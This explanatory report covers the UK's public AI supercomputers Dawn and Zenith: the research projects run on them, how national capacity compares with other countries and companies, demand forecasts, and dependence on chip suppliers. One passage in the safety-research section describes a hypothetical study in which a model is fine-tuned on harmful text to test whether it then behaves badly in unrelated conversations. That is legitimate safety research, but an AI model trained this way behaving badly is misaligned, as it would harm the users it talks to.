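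### What does "over 350 projects" count?

The UK government said in January 2026 that Dawn had supported "over 350 projects", but did not define a project or say what period the figure covered. Varsity called them "publicly funded projects", which does not make clear whether the total includes projects by Cambridge's own researchers and the 2024 test users.

The government's figure of 350 projects on Dawn looks high compared with an evaluation of the whole AIRR. The consultancy London Economics, working for the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, found that 43 universities were responsible for 414 projects on Dawn and Isambard-AI together, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). The evaluation uses a supercomputer ranking from November 2025, so its count probably ends around the same time as the government's. If all 350 of Dawn's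 projects were among the 414, Isambard-AI would have had only about 64 to itself, despite having five times as many chips.

The government's figure of 350 may include projects that the 414 leaves out, such as those run by companies and by Cambridge staff who got access to Dawn before the AIRR opened nationally. Dawn had been running for two years when the government gave that figure, so 350 projects would be about 14 a month. Or officials may have mistakenly attributed a total for the whole AIRR to Dawn.

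Many of the projects were probably small. UKRI offers Gateway awards partly for trial runs. At 10,000 GPU hours each, the full Gateway award, 350 projects would have used 3.5 million GPU hours, less than five months of Dawn's time. A test of whether a program runs well on Intel's chips counts as a project but is unlikely to lead to a scientific paper.

Papers that credit Dawn are hard to find. The University of Cambridge asks users to include a standard acknowledgement, but not everyone follows the wording. Searching for the grant number doesn't help much either, because Dawn and Zenith share it.

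### Mapping the world's land from satellites

*TESSERA* (Jaffer, Feng and colleagues, 2025) does credit Dawn. Most of the team works at Cambridge. Their model condenses a year of satellite observations of any 10-metre square of land into 128 numbers, which other researchers can use to map crops or forests.

Clouds are the main difficulty. Satellites pass over a field many times a year, but they often photograph only cloud. The usual solution is to merge several images into one clear picture, but this loses the changes over the season, which are often the best way to tell two crops apart. Two fields can look equally green in June even if farmers harvest one in July and the other in October.

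TESSERA keeps the separate dates. Its training works like this:

1. For one square of land, the program collects a year of radar readings from the Sentinel-1 satellites, which work through cloud, and a year of optical readings from Sentinel-2. It leaves out the cloudy dates.
2. It picks 40 dates at random from each set, then does so again, which gives two partial records of the same square.
3. A neural network turns each record into 128 numbers.
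4. The program adjusts the network so that the two records give matching numbers.

The network therefore has to pick up what stays true of the land whichever days happened to be clear. To measure the match, the program expands the 128 numbers to 16,384 and processes 32,768 squares together. It then calculates a table of correlations, C, in which the entry C<sub>ij</sub> compares the i-th number from the first record with the j-th number from the second. Training reduces this quantity, known as the Barlow Twins loss:

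Σ<sub>i</sub> (1 − C<sub>ii</sub>)² + 0.005 × Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> C<sub>ij</sub>²

The first part is zero when each number is perfectly correlated between the two records. The second part is zero when different numbers carry different information. Without it, the network could satisfy the first part by repeating one fact, such as how green the land is on average, in every position. The 0.005 stops the second part from swamping the first, since it adds up about 268 million terms and the first adds up only 16,384. (The team also used a second penalty, which discourages the network from fitting its training data too closely.)

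Nobody has to identify crops or trees up to this point. A researcher who knows what grows in a few fields can then train a small extra network to recognise the same crops elsewhere from their 128 numbers.

The team compared TESSERA with other satellite models on several tasks. In this table, every model had all the available training examples.

| Task | Measure | TESSERA | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
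| Tree species in Germany | Accuracy score (F1), out of 100 | 78.0 | 76.9 |
| Field parcels in France | Overlap with true map, out of 100 | 50.7 | 51.1 |
| Crop map of Austria | Overlap with true map, out of 100 | 53.1 | 34.0 |
| Forest biomass in Finland | Error in tonnes per hectare | 27.4 | 29.6 |
| Forest height in Borneo | Error in metres | 12.2 | 15.6 |

TESSERA's advantage is often greater when examples are scarce. In a test of identifying Austrian crops from 1 per cent of the examples, it scored 66 out of 100 and Google's AlphaEarth scored 37. This matters because someone usually has to collect the examples on the ground.

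TESSERA's results are good, but less one-sided than the Austrian figures suggest. Its biggest leads in the table are on the Austrian and Borneo tests, which the team itself contributed. On the French fields it came a close second. A specialised model that won an open competition on the Finnish forests was still slightly more accurate, with an error of 25.9 tonnes against TESSERA's 26.6 when the team capped implausibly high values. TESSERA also becomes much less accurate where satellites get fewer than about 10 to 20 clear views a year.

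It is unclear how much of this work was done on Dawn. Jaffer and colleagues did the main training, on about 800 million squares, with 16 AMD MI300X GPUs, but Dawn has only Intel GPUs. They thank AMD and the cloud company Vultr along with Dawn, so one of those two companies probably provided the AMD chips. Dawn may have been used for earlier experiments or to make the finished maps, for which the model has to process each of the roughly 1.5 trillion 10-metre squares of land in the world once for every year of data. Future versions of the model should be easy to move to Zenith, which uses later chips from the same AMD series.

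### Forecasting sea ice

IceNet, a project led by the British Antarctic Survey and the Alan Turing Institute, forecasts daily sea ice cover up to three months ahead. It has used Dawn almost from the start, according to Fletcher and Bevan's *Under the bonnet at Dawn the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, a University of Cambridge feature from March 2025.

A traditional forecasting model calculates the physics of the ice, ocean and air for each forecast, which can take hours or days. IceNet, a neural network, is slow to train but can then make a forecast in seconds, so forecasters can run it many times to compare possible outcomes. They can also run it on a laptop aboard a ship.

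The Arctic is warming quickly, so a network trained only on past ice would learn from conditions that are disappearing. The team also trains IceNet on simulations of the future climate, then fine-tunes it on real satellite observations. The simulations include ice conditions that no satellite has recorded yet, and the fine-tuning can correct some of the simulations' errors. The network has to be retrained regularly as new observations arrive, which is the main reason the team needs a supercomputer.

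IceNet has outperformed a leading physics-based model at predicting summer ice, particularly in extreme years, but its developers first published that result in 2021, two years before Dawn existed. Dawn's contribution was to make training "significantly faster", though Fletcher and Bevan do not give a training time or name the machine they are comparing it with. Scott Hosking, who leads the project, reported an improvement from retraining on Zenith but does not seem to have published its size.

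Developers have already built the forecasts into tools for marine navigation and wildlife protection. Icebreakers burn a lot of fuel, so a captain who knows where the ice will be thin can save some of it.

### Screening for kidney cancer

Bill McGough, a Cambridge PhD student, is using Dawn to develop a model that could do much of the work of checking CT scans for kidney cancer. The disease kills around 5,000 people a year in the UK and often causes no symptoms until it is advanced. CT scans can find it earlier, but paying radiologists to examine millions of them would be very expensive.

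He trains it on hundreds of sets of scans taken as a dye spreads through the patient's body. The dye lights up different tissues in turn, so the model learns how healthy organs and tumours behave. He hopes it can then find tumours in scans made with less dye and less radiation, which would be safer for people who are probably healthy.

The available numbers come from an earlier version of the system. In *Automated Small Kidney Cancer Detection in Non-Contrast Computed Tomography*, McGough, Buddenkotte and colleagues (2023) trained it on 1,348 cases and tested it on 64. In scans without dye, it found 61.9 per cent of cancers up to 4 centimetres across and correctly cleared 92.7 per cent of cases without one. They finished the paper on 12 December 2023, the month Dawn admitted its first seven research groups, so they probably did the work on other computers.

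Those rates would not be good enough for mass screening. Suppose 20 in every 10,000 people screened have a small kidney cancer. The system would find about 12 of them, miss 8 and raise a false alarm for about 730 healthy people. Only one in 60 of the people it flagged would have cancer. McGough hopes to make screening feasible for around 2 million people a year. At the same rates, that would mean about 146,000 false alarms a year.

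Fletcher and Bevan report that, by March 2025, initial findings showed the AI to be as accurate as radiologists looking at the same scans, but they give no figures. Even if the AI does match radiologists, that may not be enough, because radiologists can miss small tumours. A health service would want to know how many cancers the system finds early, how many false alarms it causes and what the follow-up tests cost.

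### Designing cancer vaccines

The government's main example of Dawn's "real-world impact" was personalised cancer vaccines. Mutations in a tumour change some of its proteins. Cells cut up their proteins and display the fragments on their surface, where immune cells called T cells inspect them. A vaccine could train a patient's T cells to attack cells that display the altered fragments.

Choosing the fragments is difficult because a tumour can have hundreds of mutations, and only a few produce a fragment that the cell displays and a T cell recognises. The display molecules also differ from person to person, so a fragment that works for one patient may be useless for another.

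Current software often predicts parts of this process separately, according to *What if Every Patient's Immune System Could be Guided by the World's Most Powerful Computers to Fight Cancer* (2026), an article about a British project to design vaccines with supercomputers. Errors then build up. If three programs each predict one step correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, all three will be right only 51 per cent of the time. Researchers hope one large model, trained on many kinds of biological data, could follow a mutation's effects from the cell to the immune response.

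A team at the University of Oxford won 10,000 GPU hours on Dawn to build a model of this kind, as New College, Oxford's *First Year DPhil granted AI supercomputing award to research cancer vaccine* reports. It is using public data on tumours. The university's Nuffield Department of Medicine says the discoveries will go into the Oxford Neoantigen Atlas, an open resource for vaccine researchers. (A neoantigen is one of the altered fragments.)

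The awarded computing time could train a model of about 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed. However, both Oxford announcements are about the award and give no results.

The University of Bristol's *Bristol Centre for Supercomputing receives National Infrastructure Excellence Award* describes a more ambitious vaccine programme, which combines AI models with robotic laboratories so that each round of experiments can improve the next round of predictions. The government's 2026 cancer plan cites the programme as one of ten examples of excellent British research, and ARIA, the state agency for high-risk research, supports it. This shows that funders have confidence in the idea, but it isn't evidence that the vaccines work. It is also unclear whether the programme has used Dawn.

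### Fusion, climate and digital twins

In February 2024, the University of Cambridge described three more uses for Dawn, all of them mostly plans at that stage.

The largest was fusion. The UKAEA wanted to use Dawn to help design STEP, a prototype power plant it intends to build at West Burton in Nottinghamshire. UKAEA engineers would create "digital twins", detailed simulations of the plasma and the machinery around it, and test designs on them before building anything. Rob Akers of the UKAEA argued that this was the only way to meet the timetable. In its article on the June 2026 launch, the university said AI-powered simulation was speeding up progress towards commercial fusion, but it credited Sunrise, the UKAEA's own machine, and gave no findings.

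Rain depends on how water in clouds turns into drops and ice, but climate models detailed enough to represent this well can cover only a small area. Jack Atkinson, a research software engineer at Cambridge, planned to train an AI system on the detailed models and use what it learned in simulations of the whole planet. If this works, a global model could produce more realistic rain without simulating every cloud.

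The third use was in medicine. Peter Coveney of University College London is working towards a digital twin of the human body, which would let doctors test a drug on a simulated patient before a real one. His collaborators had modelled the body's 60,000 miles of blood vessels before Dawn, and he planned to continue the research on the new machine. He saw drug discovery as an earlier benefit, with AI and physical simulations together screening large numbers of possible drugs.

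### What have people used Zenith for?

IceNet is the only named project known to have used Zenith by the time of the launch. The University of Cambridge also said at the time that researchers were "beginning to build NHS-scale cancer AI models". It did not identify the researchers or specify the type of cancer or the number of patients.

Models like that would need access to confidential medical records, which an ordinary shared supercomputer is not designed to protect. The FRIDGE project is trying to create a secure area on the AIRR's machines that meets NHS standards and admits only approved researchers. The Alan Turing Institute leads the project, with Cambridge, Bristol and University College London as partners. DARE UK's *Early Adopters* lists a budget of £399,999 over 14 months. The team plans to publish the software and legal agreements so that others can reuse them.

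No published paper seems to credit Zenith yet. Most of the first Gateway projects on it will finish in early 2027, and papers usually take several more months.

The shorter waiting times that ministers hoped for in January will take even longer to achieve, and ministers did not link them to any project at Cambridge. Even if someone trains a suitable model on Zenith, hospitals will have to test it on their own patients, get it approved and change how their staff work before it can shorten waits.

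### Has anyone used them for AI safety research?

Safety research was one of the AIRR's original aims, and the government promised its own safety researchers priority access. It is unclear whether anyone, including those researchers, has used Dawn or Zenith for safety research.

The University of Cambridge's articles about Dawn in 2024 and 2025 and about Zenith in 2026 cover energy, medicine and the environment, but mention no safety projects. The UK government's emphasis has also changed. Its June 2026 guide to the AIRR justified the programme by the need to speed up AI innovation and support economic growth.

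This is weak evidence that no safety research has taken place. The university's articles describe only about half a dozen of Dawn's projects, and a government team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities might not want publicity. Such a team would also have had good reason to prefer Isambard-AI for its size and its Nvidia chips.

A safety project would not need a large share of Zenith. For example, a researcher might test whether training a model on a small amount of harmful text makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 12 GPU hours, so one Gateway award would be enough to make hundreds of versions with different amounts and types of harmful text.

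## How much computing power does the UK now have, and how much does it need?

Zenith and Isambard-AI together have about 27 of the government's "AI exaflops", and ministers want 420 by 2030. The two machines are large enough for most university projects, but they could not train a model to rival those of the leading AI companies. The country's need for computing is harder to estimate, because the headline figures from the main study of demand are too high to believe.

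### How does Zenith compare with Isambard-AI?

The government has not specified the precision of an AI exaflop, but it can be inferred from the size of Isambard-AI. Each of that machine's 5,448 chips includes a GPU of the same design as Nvidia's H100. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an unofficial online map of the country's public machines, lists the H100's rated speed as 3.958 petaflops at 8 bits with sparsity, a shortcut that doubles a chip's rating. Multiplying by 5,448 gives 21.6 exaflops, close to the government's figure of 21 for the whole AIRR in 2025. An AI exaflop therefore almost certainly means an exaflop at 8 bits with sparsity.

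On that measure, Zenith's estimated 5.8 exaflops are 27 per cent of Isambard-AI's total. One Zenith GPU has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, but Isambard-AI has more than nine times as many chips. The AIRR also shares Zenith with the NCR programme, so it would gain only 2.9 exaflops if it got half the machine's time.

The gap is wider for simulations that need 64-bit numbers, where Isambard-AI's 200 petaflops or more are almost six times Zenith's Linpack score.

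Salmon reports that Isambard-AI ranked 15th and Dawn 117th in the November 2026 TOP500 list. A year earlier they were 11th and 92nd. Zenith was 68th in June. Twenty-seven new machines joined the list in November, so Zenith would have fallen only to about 95th even if all of them were faster.

### How far away is the 2030 target?

The target of 420 AI exaflops is a twentyfold increase on 2025. Zenith provides about 1.4 per cent of it, and Zenith and Isambard-AI together provide 6.5 per cent. Providing the remaining 393 exaflops would take another 68 machines of Zenith's size.

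To reach its target by the end of 2030, the government has to double the AIRR's capacity roughly every year for four years. Capacity rose by about a quarter in the sixteen months after it published the roadmap. The government could still meet the target, since one or two large purchases late in the decade could supply most of the increase, and later chips should be faster for the same money.

Some of the growth could also come from a change in how speed is measured. If officials began quoting speeds at 4-bit precision instead of 8-bit, they could reach 420 exaflops with about half the hardware.

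### How large are public machines abroad?

Linpack is the only test that has been run on most large public supercomputers. Europe's fastest machine, JUPITER Booster in Jülich, Germany, scored 1,000 petaflops, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), which is 29 times Zenith's score. It belongs to EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme. LineShine in Shenzhen scored 2,198 petaflops, 63 times Zenith's score, and drew 42 megawatts during the test.

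EuroHPC has chosen the French state-owned company Bull to lead the construction of its next AI supercomputer, Lumi-AI (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). At about 86p to the euro, the €387 million contract is worth roughly nine times the £36 million for Cambridge.

South Korea may be a fairer comparison than the EU, which has several times Britain's population. South Korea has fewer people than the UK, and its national supercomputing centre has a machine called Hangang, which entered the November ranking in 12th place. The Chinese news report *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) gives Hangang's score as 342.6 petaflops, ten times Zenith's. Hangang is faster on this test than Isambard-AI, Zenith and Dawn combined.

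In the United States, the Department of Energy is buying two machines from AMD in a deal worth $1 billion, according to Roach. The first, Lux, ranks one place above Isambard-AI. The nearest American counterpart to the AIRR is the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation started as a pilot in 2024. It gives researchers time on existing government machines and computers that companies have donated, so it has no single machine to compare with Zenith.

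### How large are company data centres?

AI companies rarely submit their machines to the TOP500 ranking, so electricity is the easiest comparison. Zenith's 576 GPUs can draw 0.8 megawatts, and the CPUs, memory, fans and network probably bring the total to about 1 megawatt. (Sunrise, which is larger, is rated at 1.4 megawatts.) Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, was the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated that month that it had 946 megawatts of IT power, about 950 times as much as Zenith.

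Epoch AI also estimates that the AI chips installed worldwide are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, and that the five largest American cloud companies controlled about 71 per cent of this computing power at the end of 2025. The next table puts the main figures on one scale, counting each H100 as 3.958 petaflops. The American row comes from *UK public-sector AI compute*, which uses Epoch AI's data on the largest AI data centres.

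| | Equivalent number of H100s | AI exaflops | Multiple of Zenith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenith (estimated) | 1,470 | 5.8 | 1 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 21.6 | 3.7 |
| AIRR target for 2030 | 106,000 | 420 | 72 |
| Largest US AI data centres | 4.1 million | 16,400 | 2,800 |
| All AI chips worldwide | Over 15 million | Over 59,000 | Over 10,000 |

The American row shows how little of the world's AI computing power is in the AIRR. It doesn't measure how far British science is behind American science, because most of the capacity it lists is commercial. Companies use that capacity to train their own models and serve paying customers, and British researchers can rent some of it but can't apply to use it for free.

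That share is likely to shrink. The November TOP500 list had the fewest newcomers in its 33 years, and Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres taking the new hardware. The 500 machines' combined Linpack speed rose by only 4.4 per cent in six months. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing added worldwide each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that pace lasted until 2030, the AIRR would have a smaller share of the world's AI computing than in 2025, even after growing twentyfold.

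### What can researchers do with machines of this size?

A team that had the whole of Zenith for a month could do about 1.5 trillion trillion operations if its program reached 40 per cent of the machine's 16-bit peak. That is about five times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. It is enough to train a model of about 110 billion parameters on 2.2 trillion tokens, using the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. No team is likely to get the whole machine for a month, because hundreds of others are waiting.

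Zenith and Isambard-AI could not feasibly train a frontier model, meaning one as capable as the best that companies have. If xAI used all of Colossus 2 for a month-long training run, Zenith would need 79 years to do the same amount of computing, assuming the machines do equal work per unit of electricity. Zenith and Isambard-AI together would need about 17 years. A public team would also need computing power for the many smaller experiments that companies run before training a model of that size.

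At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, the chair, Sarah Edwards, said British capacity "remains well behind the United States and China" and that this limited the country's ability to train large frontier models (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). That is true, and it would still be true if the AIRR reached its target of 420 exaflops. The AIRR would then need about a year to do the computing Colossus 2 does in a month, and the companies' machines will have grown by the time it reaches that target.

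Much scientific AI is far smaller than frontier models. The TESSERA team trained its satellite model on 16 AMD GPUs, and Zenith could run 36 jobs of that size at once. One Zenith node can also hold a language model of about a trillion parameters, so researchers can test and adapt models that they could never have trained. But they depend on others to publish those models, and companies keep their most capable ones private. Researchers also can't use Zenith to study how a frontier model changes during training.

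### How much does the country need?

DSIT commissioned the consultancies Technopolis and London Economics to estimate British demand for AI computing up to 2035. Their survey, *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, asked people what computing they use now and what they expect to use in future. The trade body techUK passed it on to its members in its *Call for input* and told them that each organisation or research group could respond only once. A company with a thousand GPUs and a laboratory with four would therefore each send one response, so the result depends heavily on how the consultants weighted the responses.

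Salmon summarises the findings of a Technopolis report that the government published. Almost half of users have access to local or private clusters, and companies use commercial cloud services heavily. National facilities account for just under a third of academic use and about 15 per cent of the country's total demand for advanced computing.

Technopolis warns that the survey probably over-represents users of national facilities because of how respondents were recruited. If so, the true share is likely to be below 15 per cent. The bias could also affect the forecast, but it is hard to say in which direction. People who already use a free supercomputer may have more ambitious plans than the average user, or they may be less likely to know what a large company will need.

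According to Salmon, Technopolis estimates that demand will grow from 33–40 billion H100 hours a year now to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Since a year has 8,760 hours, meeting even the current demand would take about four million H100s running nonstop. By Epoch AI's estimate, that is more than a quarter of the world's AI computing power, though the UK has less than 1 per cent of the world's people.

Electricity use is a second reason for doubt. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so four million of them would draw up to 2.8 gigawatts, not counting the rest of their servers. In an evidence annex on computing, the UK government cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that all AI computing in the UK drew 1.8 gigawatts in 2024. Reaching the 2031 forecast with H100s would take about 126 million chips and 88 gigawatts, well above Britain's entire electricity demand on a winter evening.

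The 15 per cent share doesn't fit either. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours, but Isambard-AI and Dawn together could supply only about 55 million H100 hours a year. If those 55 million were 15 per cent of the total, British demand would be around 370 million hours, the equivalent of 42,000 H100s running nonstop. That is about a hundredth of the reported figure and at least physically possible. The estimate is rough because it ignores other national machines and assumes that the AIRR was fully busy.

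The most likely explanation is a mistake in the units or in scaling up the survey. Technopolis may also have counted AI services that British people use from data centres abroad, but even that would probably not add up to four million chips.

Demand is forecast to grow about thirtyfold by 2031, roughly doubling every year, and a mistake in the units would not affect that rate. The AIRR's target implies doubling capacity about every 14 months. If the forecast and the target were both met, national machines would meet a slightly smaller share of demand than they do now. But a forecast of this kind partly reflects what people hope to do, and few of them will have worked out how to pay for it.

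McKinsey forecasts slower growth. In its high-demand scenario, the power that AI computing needs in the UK grows 7.5-fold between 2024 and 2035, to 13.6 gigawatts. The two forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because each new generation of chips does more calculation per watt. McKinsey also warns of a possible shortfall of 5 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the commercial data centres that will serve shops, banks and public services. That shortfall would be thousands of times Zenith's size, and filling it was never the purpose of a research programme.

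Technopolis also used five years of academic publications to find out which subjects are turning to AI. The arts and humanities had the largest rise, at more than 200 per cent. Technopolis concludes that future demand will "likely be distributed, not concentrated in a small number of domains". That seems right about interest in AI, but the method can't easily separate a historian who trains a model to read old handwriting from one who writes an essay about chatbots and needs no GPUs.

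Applications to use the AIRR are more direct evidence of demand. In its evaluation, London Economics found that capacity had been sufficient in the programme's early period, but it saw signs that demand was starting to reach the machines' limits. This was mainly because of awards to start-ups through Sovereign AI, whose applicants have asked for more hours than Isambard-AI can supply. Free computing attracts speculative requests, so these companies would probably have bought much less at market prices.

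### What is the government building next?

At London Tech Week in June 2026, the Prime Minister announced £750 million for another AIRR supercomputer. DSIT calls it "heterogeneous", meaning that it will combine several kinds of chip. It will have a core of established hardware for general AI work, plus modules of chips specialised for inference, the running of finished models. DSIT wants it to handle large numbers of AI agents, which work through long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. The machine may later include a quantum computer.

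The budget has three parts:

- £150 million to buy new types of inference chip, through a commitment that the government makes in advance to encourage companies to develop them
- £250 million for more specialised hardware in the second phase
- £350 million for the established hardware, the data centre and its infrastructure

The first phase should open in early 2028 and use up to 10 megawatts. The second should open in the financial year 2029 to 2030 and bring the total to between 20 and 30 megawatts. Organisations that wanted to host the machine had until 10 August 2026 to express interest. Cambridge has the necessary experience, but the main hall of its current data centre has less than a tenth of the power needed.

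This machine would have to add 393 exaflops to bring the AIRR to its target of 420. At Sunrise's price of about £67,000 per GPU, £750 million would buy 11,200 GPUs with a combined 113 exaflops, so the government would need about three and a half times as much speed per pound as it got in 2026. At Zenith's efficiency, 30 megawatts would support only about 174 exaflops, so the chips would also have to do more than twice as much per watt. Specialised inference chips might meet both requirements, since they are designed for the low-precision arithmetic that the target is based on, but they would be less useful for training and of little use for simulations.

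The schedule leaves little room for delay. The second phase could open as late as March 2030, and Isambard-AI was a year late. Power could also be a problem. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reports that a much larger British project may not get enough electricity this decade.

The national supercomputer at Edinburgh is a separate project, although its budget is also up to £750 million. It belongs to UKRI's general scientific computing programme and will complement the AIRR, so it probably won't count towards the 420 exaflops. It could still help Zenith's users, because researchers whose simulations run mainly on CPUs could move to Edinburgh and leave more of Zenith for work that needs GPUs.

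The government also plans an AIRR cloud service, which would rent commercial machines for users. Renting is quicker than building, and officials can adjust how much they rent as demand changes. techUK describes a related plan for a single website, AIRRPORT, where people could submit jobs and move their data between all the AIRR's machines. At present, a user moving from Isambard-AI to Zenith has to deal with a different university, queue and type of chip.

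### Should public capacity be much larger?

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) warns that countries that lead in AI will have a clear economic advantage, and that by 2030 only a handful will have the money, computing and power to do so. On this view, a country with a few thousand public GPUs will have to accept whatever terms foreign companies offer. Its researchers will also struggle to check those companies' claims, because some abilities and faults may appear only in models too large for them to train. The UK government expects demand for frontier computing to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade, but plans to expand the AIRR only twentyfold.

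Matching the companies would be expensive. Sunrise cost about £32 million per megawatt, so a public equivalent of Colossus 2 would cost around £30 billion, fifteen times what the government has committed to all public computing up to 2030, and it would need replacing within a few years. Companies can justify spending that much because they expect customers to pay for the results, but a climate scientist with a better forecasting model has no comparable income.

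More public computing could also help the companies it is supposed to balance. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, lists "simply subsidising incumbent companies" among the risks. It recommends protecting public computing plans from industry lobbying and considering what to require of users in return for access. For example, the government could require AIRR users to publish the models that public money helped to train.

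The disagreement is partly about what the AIRR is for. Even 420 exaflops would be too little to build a British frontier model, and if that is the aim, the money might do more good elsewhere. But the AIRR doesn't need to be anywhere near the size of Colossus 2 to support research that companies have no reason to do. A better test for that purpose is how many good projects it turns away or forces to shrink, which UKRI hasn't published for Zenith. The clearest gap at Cambridge is the lack of a route for projects too large for Gateway.

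## Does buying AMD chips make the UK less dependent on one supplier?

Buying AMD chips has barely reduced the UK's dependence on Nvidia, which still provides about four-fifths of the AIRR's computing power. AMD has replaced Intel at Cambridge, so the number of chip makers available to new applicants has not grown. The purchase gives British researchers and engineers practice with an alternative to Nvidia, which could matter more when the government places larger orders. It does not reduce dependence on the United States, because all three companies are American.

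Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the UK government's January press release that the investment strengthened "computing resilience by diversifying the types of technology" that the country relies on. He did not say which risks he meant. Diversifying could protect the country if a supplier fails, lower prices, free researchers from Nvidia's software or increase national control, and the evidence is different for each.

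### Who makes the chips in Britain's public machines?

| Machine | Location | Main chips | Server maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | HPE |
| Dawn | Cambridge | 1,024 Intel Max 1550 | Dell |
| Zenith | Cambridge | About 576 AMD MI355X | Dell |
| Sunrise | Culham | 672 AMD MI355X | Dell |
| Baskerville | Birmingham | 200 Nvidia GPUs, mostly A100 | Lenovo |
| Cirrus | Edinburgh | CPUs only, 184,320 cores | HPE |

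EPSRC's *Access to High Performance Computing* (2025) describes Baskerville, Birmingham's existing machine. (EPSRC is the part of UKRI that funds engineering and physical sciences.) Birmingham doesn't seem to have announced who will make the GPUs in its new NCR machine. The NCR programme had grown from four machines to six by August, according to Cirrus (2026), and only Edinburgh's was running.

UKRI wants variety in the NCR programme so that researchers have hardware suited to their work, as the University of Edinburgh's *‘Step-change’ for UK’s digital horsepower* explains. A simulation that runs only on CPUs would need a CPU machine even if one company made every chip in the country.

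Nvidia's share of the AIRR's peak computing power depends on how much of Zenith's time goes to the NCR programme. At 16-bit precision without sparsity, Isambard-AI has a peak of about 5.4 exaflops, Zenith 1.45 and Dawn 0.86. Nvidia chips therefore provided 86 per cent of the total when the AIRR consisted of Isambard-AI and Dawn. With Zenith in place of Dawn, they provide 79 per cent. If the NCR programme uses half of Zenith's time, Nvidia's share of the capacity left for the AIRR is 88 per cent, slightly more than it was with Dawn.

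### Is the UK safer if one supplier fails?

A choice of suppliers is most useful when the country is placing an order. Intel cancelled the planned successor to Dawn's type of chip in January 2025, but Cambridge could still expand because AMD had a suitable product. Choosing a company with a small share of the market is also risky. Researchers who had adapted their programs to Intel's chips were left without the planned successor to run them on.

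Buying GPUs from several companies helps less when they all depend on the same manufacturer. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the main computing parts of the Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs in the AIRR's machines, so a blockade of Taiwan would interrupt new supplies from all three. Zenith also probably still relies on Nvidia for its network switches.

Zenith would be a poor substitute if Isambard-AI failed. It has about 27 per cent of Isambard-AI's 16-bit speed and has its own users. Unlike Zenith's CPUs, Isambard-AI's are based on Arm designs, so researchers moving to Cambridge would have to reinstall or recompile their software, even the parts that never use a GPU.

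Having two sites probably protects users from breakdowns more than buying from two chip makers does. Dawn shut down in June because the data centre's cooling could not cope with the heat, and an Nvidia machine in the same hall would have had the same problem. Buying from two chip makers protects against fewer kinds of fault, such as a security flaw in one company's software that forces operators to take every machine using it offline.

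### Does competition lower the price?

Nvidia has little reason to offer a discount to a customer that cannot switch suppliers. A customer can credibly threaten to buy elsewhere if its staff can already run AMD machines and its users have programs that work on them. Matt Clifford made this point in 2025 as part of his argument for using several hardware providers.

The UK is a small customer. At the exchange rate in ITPro's report on the NCR programme, £36 million is about $48 million, a twentieth of the US Department of Energy's $1 billion deal with AMD. The government doesn't seem to have published any rival bids for Zenith, so outsiders can't tell whether competition affected the price.

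The next AIRR supercomputer will be a better test. DSIT has set aside £350 million of its budget for hardware from established companies and for the data centre, and has not named a chip maker. If £200 million of that went on hardware, a 5 per cent discount would save £10 million, more than a quarter of what the government spent on the Cambridge expansion.

### Does it free researchers from Nvidia's software?

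Zenith makes it much easier for PyTorch users to switch from Nvidia chips, partly because PyTorch's AMD version accepts code written with Nvidia's names. But they still write code in Nvidia's terms, and AMD has to keep up with Nvidia's changes.

AMD publishes most of the source code for its ROCm software, whereas Nvidia keeps much of CUDA private. Outside engineers can inspect ROCm and fix some of its faults. But AMD writes ROCm for its own chips, and a programmer who spends months tuning a program for the MI355X may find it just as hard to leave AMD as to leave Nvidia.

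StackHPC, a small British company that works on the Cambridge machines' software, is a more encouraging example. It helped to build the Intel-based Dawn (University of Cambridge, 2025) and then worked on Zenith. Cambridge was therefore able to change its chip maker and keep a software partner that knew its systems. However, StackHPC still relies on AMD for the drivers and compilers that make the GPUs work, and Cambridge relies on the expertise of one small firm.

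### What could the United States still control?

The US government has the most power before a machine is delivered. It can require a licence to export advanced chips and refuse to grant one, whether the seller is Nvidia, AMD or Intel. Zenith's chips are already in the UK and run software installed there, so a ban on new exports would not stop them working.

Over several years, however, Cambridge will need spare parts, security updates and help from AMD's engineers, and US restrictions could cut off all three. If 5 per cent of Zenith's working GPUs failed each year and Cambridge could not replace them, 494 of the original 576 would still work after three years. A lack of security updates could become a serious problem sooner, because many outside users log in to the machine.

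AMD could also stop supporting the MI355X in new versions of ROCm for commercial reasons. Zenith would still run the old versions, but its users would gradually lose access to new AI software.

American rules can also affect who uses a machine abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, says it wants to stop customers avoiding existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

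The rule also requires licences for chip exports to five more countries, not including the UK. The rule could still affect the AIRR if a British company with a Chinese parent applied for a large award. A Gateway project might be too small to count as "significant", and it is unclear how the rule treats chips installed before November. The same questions would arise with Nvidia's chips.

An American decision can quickly affect British users. During a dispute in June 2026, Anthropic switched off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after a US order banned foreign nationals from using them, according to *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026). Hazell, who works for the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, concludes that when a country rents AI from abroad, someone else can switch it off.

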